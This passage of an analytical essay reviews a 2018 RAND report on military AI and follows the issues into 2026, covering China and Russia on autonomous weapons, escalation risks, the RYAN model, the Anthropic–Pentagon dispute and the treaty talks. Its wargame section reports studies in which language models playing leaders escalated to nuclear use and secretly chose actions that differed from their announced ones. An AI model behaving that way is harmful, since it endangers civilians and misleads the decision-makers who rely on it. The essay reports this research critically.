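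According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), China's delegation also stressed that the proposed ban would cover only the use of these weapons, so states could still develop them. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The same commentary, which Lawfare also published, notes that China had supported a legally binding protocol in a December 2016 paper but left this out of its April 2018 paper.

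### Whether China would honour a ban

China's record on other weapons is mixed. It joined the treaty against biological weapons in 1984, but the US State Department said in 2002 and 2006 that China appeared to have an active programme. By 2010 the department was mainly concerned that China had not acknowledged its earlier programme or proved that it had destroyed its stocks. China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and does not seem to have an active chemical weapons programme, although Chinese companies have sold Iran equipment that could help make such weapons. China never signed the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and it makes both openly.

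Blinding lasers are the closest precedent, because China cited the treaty against them as a model. After signing it, China stopped making the ZM-87, a laser that could blind people permanently. It kept developing lasers that reportedly blind people only temporarily, and Chinese forces have pointed lasers at American aircraft near Djibouti and over the East China Sea. Morgan and colleagues judge that China has followed the treaty's wording but not its intent.

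Morgan and colleagues conclude that China shows more restraint where it has signed a treaty than where it has not. Their examples fit this pattern but do not show that the treaties caused the restraint, since governments tend to agree to ban weapons they can do without. Morgan and colleagues concede that nobody can know what China would have done without the treaties. Compliance with a ban on LAWS would also be harder to check than compliance with a ban on lasers, because the forbidden feature might be a software setting.

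Even so, the report argues that Washington could gain by negotiating over China's proposed ban. American policy was already stricter than the proposal, so the ban would barely constrain the United States. It would give China at least one clear obligation that other governments could criticise it for breaking. The talks might also push China to review the legality of new weapons. A scholar in the PLA Navy's court system had written that China hardly did this.

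These gains depend on changing the definition, because a ban that covers no real weapon would have no effect. Morgan and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that a weapon must learn. They describe this as narrowing the definition, but removing a requirement would widen it. The wider definition would still not cover the loitering munition in the table, because it attacks only one kind of target, so American negotiators would have to remove the fourth criterion too.

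### Whether the ethical concerns really differed

Morgan and colleagues write in the summary that China and Russia lack America's ethical concerns. Their final chapter is milder, saying that both countries had acknowledged ethical concerns, but that Russia gave them low priority and China had defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) too narrowly to limit its own weapons.

The stronger statement is based partly on interviews with a handful of specialists on each country, and the researchers surveyed only the American public. Their interviewees were certain that Russia would have no qualms about faking videos, but this was an informed guess based on its past propaganda. The Russia analyst Samuel Bendett told them that Russia was not treating AI as an ethical issue because its military still had very little autonomous technology to worry about.

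Some people and companies in China and Russia shared the Western concerns. In a 2017 book, the technology company Tencent argued that autonomous weapons must distinguish soldiers from civilians. Several Chinese technology executives called for a ban, and state media covered the idea fairly favourably. Igor Popov, a retired Russian colonel, complained that his country's defence ministry told the public nothing about such questions.

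These people had much less influence than their American counterparts. China had no equivalent of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Morgan and colleagues found it hard to imagine a large Chinese AI company refusing an important military contract, as Google's employees had pressed their company to do. China's privacy rules protected consumers from companies but left wide exceptions for national security. The United States also had a public policy on autonomous weapons and a more open process than China's for reviewing them.

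Morgan and colleagues also explained similar behaviour differently depending on the country. They counted American officers' avoidance of a missile that might hit the wrong ship as evidence of a policy of restraint. They expected Chinese and Russian leaders to avoid unreliable weapons too, but attributed this to operational and strategic self-interest. China, like the United States, seemed to have avoided building robots that select and fire at targets without a person's approval. The report therefore offers clear evidence of a difference in openness and outside pressure, but little evidence on whether Chinese or Russian commanders had fewer scruples.

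### The three countries in 2025 and 2026

The most outdated part of the report's account is its description of American restraint. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Its seven leading projects include AI-powered swarms and software agents for managing battles, according to the department's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that one of the projects is called Swarm Forge.

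Secretary Pete Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" in remarks published by Air University, the Air Force's education centre. He told the department's AI office to measure how quickly each project puts AI into use and to report at least monthly. The naval officer Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the strategy also sets a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to keep military users close to the newest models.

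None of this shows that American swarms will attack without human approval. RAND's forecast of continued investment in software has also held up, since the projects include a platform that gives staff access to generative AI and an effort to turn intelligence into weapons faster. But American leaders do not seem to find swarms unattractive now.

China's stated policy has changed little. China (2025) told the states in the UN weapons talks that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law and "strive to minimize collateral casualties". In 2022 it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but its criteria for unacceptable weapons still began with lethality and the absence of human control. RAND's judgment that Chinese policy would leave Chinese weapons largely unrestricted still looks right. China's hardware has advanced. At a parade in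 Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed large underwater drones and the GJ-11, a stealth attack drone developed from the Sharp Sword programme RAND had described, though how much their software decides cannot be judged from a parade.

Morgan and colleagues predicted that Russia's reservations about autonomy would disappear if it felt its existence was at stake, either at home or in neighbouring countries. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has tested this prediction. Both armies now use enormous numbers of small attack drones, and each jams the radio links that the other's pilots need. Some drones on both sides therefore carry software that keeps them locked on a target chosen by the pilot, even after the pilot loses contact. These drones are still semiautonomous because a person picks the target.

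In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. If that is accurate, Russia has gone further, but Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its description is limited evidence of how well the drone works or how often Russia uses it. Jamming explains the trend at least as well as Russia's sense of threat does, since Ukraine has moved in the same direction. RAND was right to stress Russian electronic warfare, but it paid much less attention to cheap attack drones, which have mattered far more in Ukraine than robotic tanks like the Uran-9.

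## Escalation risk and the recommendations

Jamming has encouraged a kind of autonomy in Ukraine that could start or widen a much larger war if nuclear powers confronted each other. Morgan and colleagues identify four strategic risks.

### The four strategic risks

Uncrewed systems could lower the threshold for using force because they keep a country's own soldiers out of danger. A leader who would hesitate to risk pilots may send armed drones instead of trying diplomacy. Civilians near the target would still be in danger, so more frequent attacks could kill more of them, and each attack could escalate the conflict. But uncrewed systems can also make restraint easier. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

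Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict widens or intensifies without either side intending it. Suppose two navies patrol close together with weapons that respond automatically. One system misidentifies a manoeuvre as an attack and fires, and the other fires back. Several exchanges may be over before either government hears of the first, and neither can easily tell whether the other side made an error or gave an order. Some experts call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index plunged within minutes. People may have more time to react than traders did, because ships and missiles take time to move, but no authority can stop two hostile navies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

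Proliferation is a risk because private companies and universities do much of the research and publish many of their results and tools. Small drones, facial recognition and explosives are available separately, and a terrorist group might combine them. Morgan and colleagues cite cyber weapons as a precedent, noting that more than 30 countries had military cyber programmes by 2018 and that criminals were using similar tools. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that large language models have since made military AI easier to obtain, because small states can license a model instead of training one.

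The last risk concerns second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a country could still fire after a surprise attack. They deter an attacker only if some would survive, so states hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who considered whether AI might one day locate all of an adversary's launchers.

An attacker would need almost perfect information to destroy all of a country's launchers. If the country has 50 and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, five survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, that chance rises to about 60 percent. But deterrence could fail well before the technology is that good, because a government that merely believes its launchers are exposed has a reason to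 fire them before it loses them.

Competition could make all of these dangers worse. A government can put a weapon into service sooner if it cuts testing. Its rivals cannot see how much testing it did, so they may assume it did little and cut their own. Each decision may look sensible to the government making it, but all the governments end up with less reliable weapons and perhaps no lasting advantage. Morgan and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom".

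Self-interest slows the race somewhat, because no commander wants a weapon that might hit friendly forces. It does less to prevent failures that appear only when two countries' systems interact. Neither side can test its software against the other's real software, so even a careful military could miss these failures.

### RYAN and the 40 percent threshold

Software can also raise the risk of war without controlling a weapon. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer model called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to compare the overall strength of the Soviet Union and the United States. According to *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (2021), the model covered 40,000 military, political and economic factors, including 292 indicators that agents reported from abroad, and more than 200 people entered the data. Soviet leaders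 considered the balance stable if their country had at least 70 percent of American strength.

According to intelligence archives that Morgan and colleagues cite, the KGB and the armed forces were to recommend a nuclear first strike if Soviet power fell below 40 percent of American power. The reasoning was that a country so far behind might soon face an American first strike, so it should attack while it could.

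RYAN shows how decision support can make an attack easier to recommend. Analysts turned uncertain reports into numbers, and the model combined thousands of these into a single figure, which hid the uncertainty. A threshold then tied that figure to an action. A fall from 41 to 39 percent might have come from just a few bad entries, but it would have changed the advice from waiting to attacking.

RYAN is a limited warning about AI. Soviet officials chose the threshold, and the Kremlin would still have had to decide whether to act. The officials also built the model because they already feared an attack, so RYAN is better evidence that software can reinforce a fear than that it can create one. Morgan and colleagues call the leadership's dependence on RYAN remarkable, but no Soviet leader ever had to choose whether to follow its advice.

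### Wargames and crisis simulations

Morgan and colleagues had little direct evidence for the strategic risks, so they reasoned from Cold War history, past accidents, financial markets and their interviewees' fears. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), also at RAND, described a wargame set in a fictional future conflict in which both sides made wide use of AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. One game can show that such an outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

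Researchers can now run many more games by letting language models play the leaders. In the most detailed of these experiments, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crises over 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

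| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons (% of games) | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack (%) | Reached all-out nuclear war (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action taken was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

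Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one and told only that player it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The same accident would have done less harm earlier in the crisis, when both sides were further from all-out war.

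A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

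Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. If turns were independent, a 2 percent chance of use on each turn would produce at least one use in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still much lower than 64 percent, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the scenarios and from models responding to each other's threats.

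For a commander seeking advice, the inconsistency may be more worrying than the average. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied by country, with models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this may reflect real differences in strategy.

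Neither experiment included human players, so neither can show that the models were more dangerous than people. Another study, which both papers cite, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that it is also unclear why models escalate.

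These simulations give good reason to keep language models from advising on nuclear crises until researchers understand the models better. They give much less support to fears of a flash war, because they tested advice and strategy, not weapons reacting to each other in seconds. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a later RAND study for the British government, still found "deep uncertainty" about the effects of military AI.

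### The six recommendations

Morgan and colleagues address three recommendations to the leaders of the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense:

- **Prepare forces for wars in which AI is prominent.** The United States should stay ahead in military AI, teach officers when a person should be in, on or out of the loop, and train operators realistically so that they trust their systems neither too much nor too little.
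- **Understand the ethical concerns of technologists, companies and the public.** The Pentagon should repeat surveys over time and talk directly to the people who are worried.
- **Explain publicly how the military reduces ethical risks.** Leaders should draw attention to Directive 3000.09, say more about testing, and point out that most investment goes into defensive systems and data analysis.

The other three are for the Air Force, the Joint Staff and other defence bodies working with the State Department:

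- **Follow the UN talks on autonomous weapons.** Statements there may reveal what China, Russia and allied governments think.
- **Cooperate with allies.** They should share technology, align their policies and eventually agree on compatible rules of engagement.
- **Explore confidence-building measures with China, Russia and others.** These are steps short of a treaty, such as common safety and testing standards, that lower the risk of misunderstanding.

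The first recommendation is in tension with the warning about a race. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge the dangers of arms races but consider it "unacceptable" to let rivals develop these weapons unopposed. They want the United States to compete with "all necessary precautions", but they don't say what it should do if the precautions make it slower than China. The advice would have been more useful if it had included a minimum standard of testing that no deadline could override.

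Morgan and colleagues describe nuclear war as the worst possible result of military AI, but none of their six recommendations is a specific limit on AI in nuclear planning or warning systems.

### Matching an enemy's full autonomy

The report's most contentious advice comes in its closing pages, after the recommendations. Morgan and colleagues want lethal autonomous weapons to operate semiautonomously in most cases, but they write that if an enemy starts to use full autonomy, US forces "should be able to match this escalation" within the law of armed conflict.

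To follow this advice, a commander has to know how much autonomy the enemy is giving its weapons, which Morgan and colleagues themselves consider difficult. A fast, well-coordinated attack could come from fully autonomous weapons or from skilled operators. If American commanders mistake skilled operators for autonomous weapons and remove their own operators from the loop, they escalate first, and the enemy may then do the same.

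Morgan and colleagues require a human override "in all cases", even though they define full autonomy as operation without one. The override would not make it much safer to match an enemy's autonomy, because forces would most want to do so when the communications link is jammed or the fighting is too fast for human control, and the override would fail in those conditions.

The best defence of the advice is that American forces would be able to match an enemy that removes human control, but not obliged to. An enemy gains less from removing it if it knows that they can respond in kind. Force protection is a stronger argument than deterrence. A ship's crew facing hundreds of autonomous drones may die if an operator has to approve every shot. Many Americans seemed to accept this reasoning, given how much support for autonomous weapons rose in RAND's survey when the enemy had them.

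Force protection justifies a narrower policy than the one Morgan and colleagues propose. A ship can shoot down drones automatically while a supervisor watches, as Aegis already allows, and the crew can see that drones are attacking without knowing their autonomy setting. Force protection does not justify letting American missiles search for human targets without supervision just because the enemy's missiles do. Deterrence might justify that, but only if the enemy can tell what American weapons can do. Players in RAND's wargame used autonomy settings as signals, but a real adversary might doubt the signal or miss it.

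### Project Maven and the Anthropic dispute

The recommendations about public trust were partly a response to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon's footage-sorting programme. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees reportedly signed a letter asking the company never to build "warfare technology". Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

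After the withdrawal, Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the project, and Maven software now has a central role in NATO intelligence, according to the Belfer Center. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all dropped earlier bans on military use of their models. Morgan and colleagues were right that many companies would work with the military, but there is little sign that public outreach changed their minds. Commercial competition and the war in Ukraine are at least as plausible as explanations.

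The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

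The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

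Morgan and colleagues treated industry's concerns mainly as a lack of trust that the Pentagon could repair by listening and explaining. The Anthropic case is about whether a supplier has the power to limit how the military uses its product. The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. But a company that risks a damaging designation for asking for such limits has less reason to raise its concerns, which works against the RAND team's recommendation that the Pentagon listen to them.

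### Declarations and treaty talks

Governments have made some progress on confidence-building. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. They commit to testing military AI, training its operators to guard against automation bias, and keeping the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration resembles the political commitment that Morgan and colleagues had suggested, and shares its weakness of not being legally binding. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it does little to build confidence in the relationships where escalation would be most dangerous.

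China did agree to a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some such commitment. These promises would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but not software that advises a leader to launch them, so RYAN would have complied.

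A treaty on autonomous weapons has proved harder. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Russia held up the talks in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

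The conference ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties reached only a minimal consensus.

Morgan and colleagues forecast in 2018 that no ban or other international regulation was likely in the near term, because the major military powers saw too much value in the technology. Eight years later there is still no treaty, and their explanation holds up well. They did not foresee how far support for regulation would spread. They counted 26 states in favour of a ban, mostly developing countries without advanced AI. The 98 states that favour a binding instrument are not directly comparable, since it could regulate some weapons instead of banning them all, but they represent a much broader movement.

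The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, gives these countries another route. In November 2025 its disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to five, with the United States and Russia opposed. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did with landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty might discourage its members from buying autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the American, Chinese or Russian forces that worried RAND unless those governments joined.
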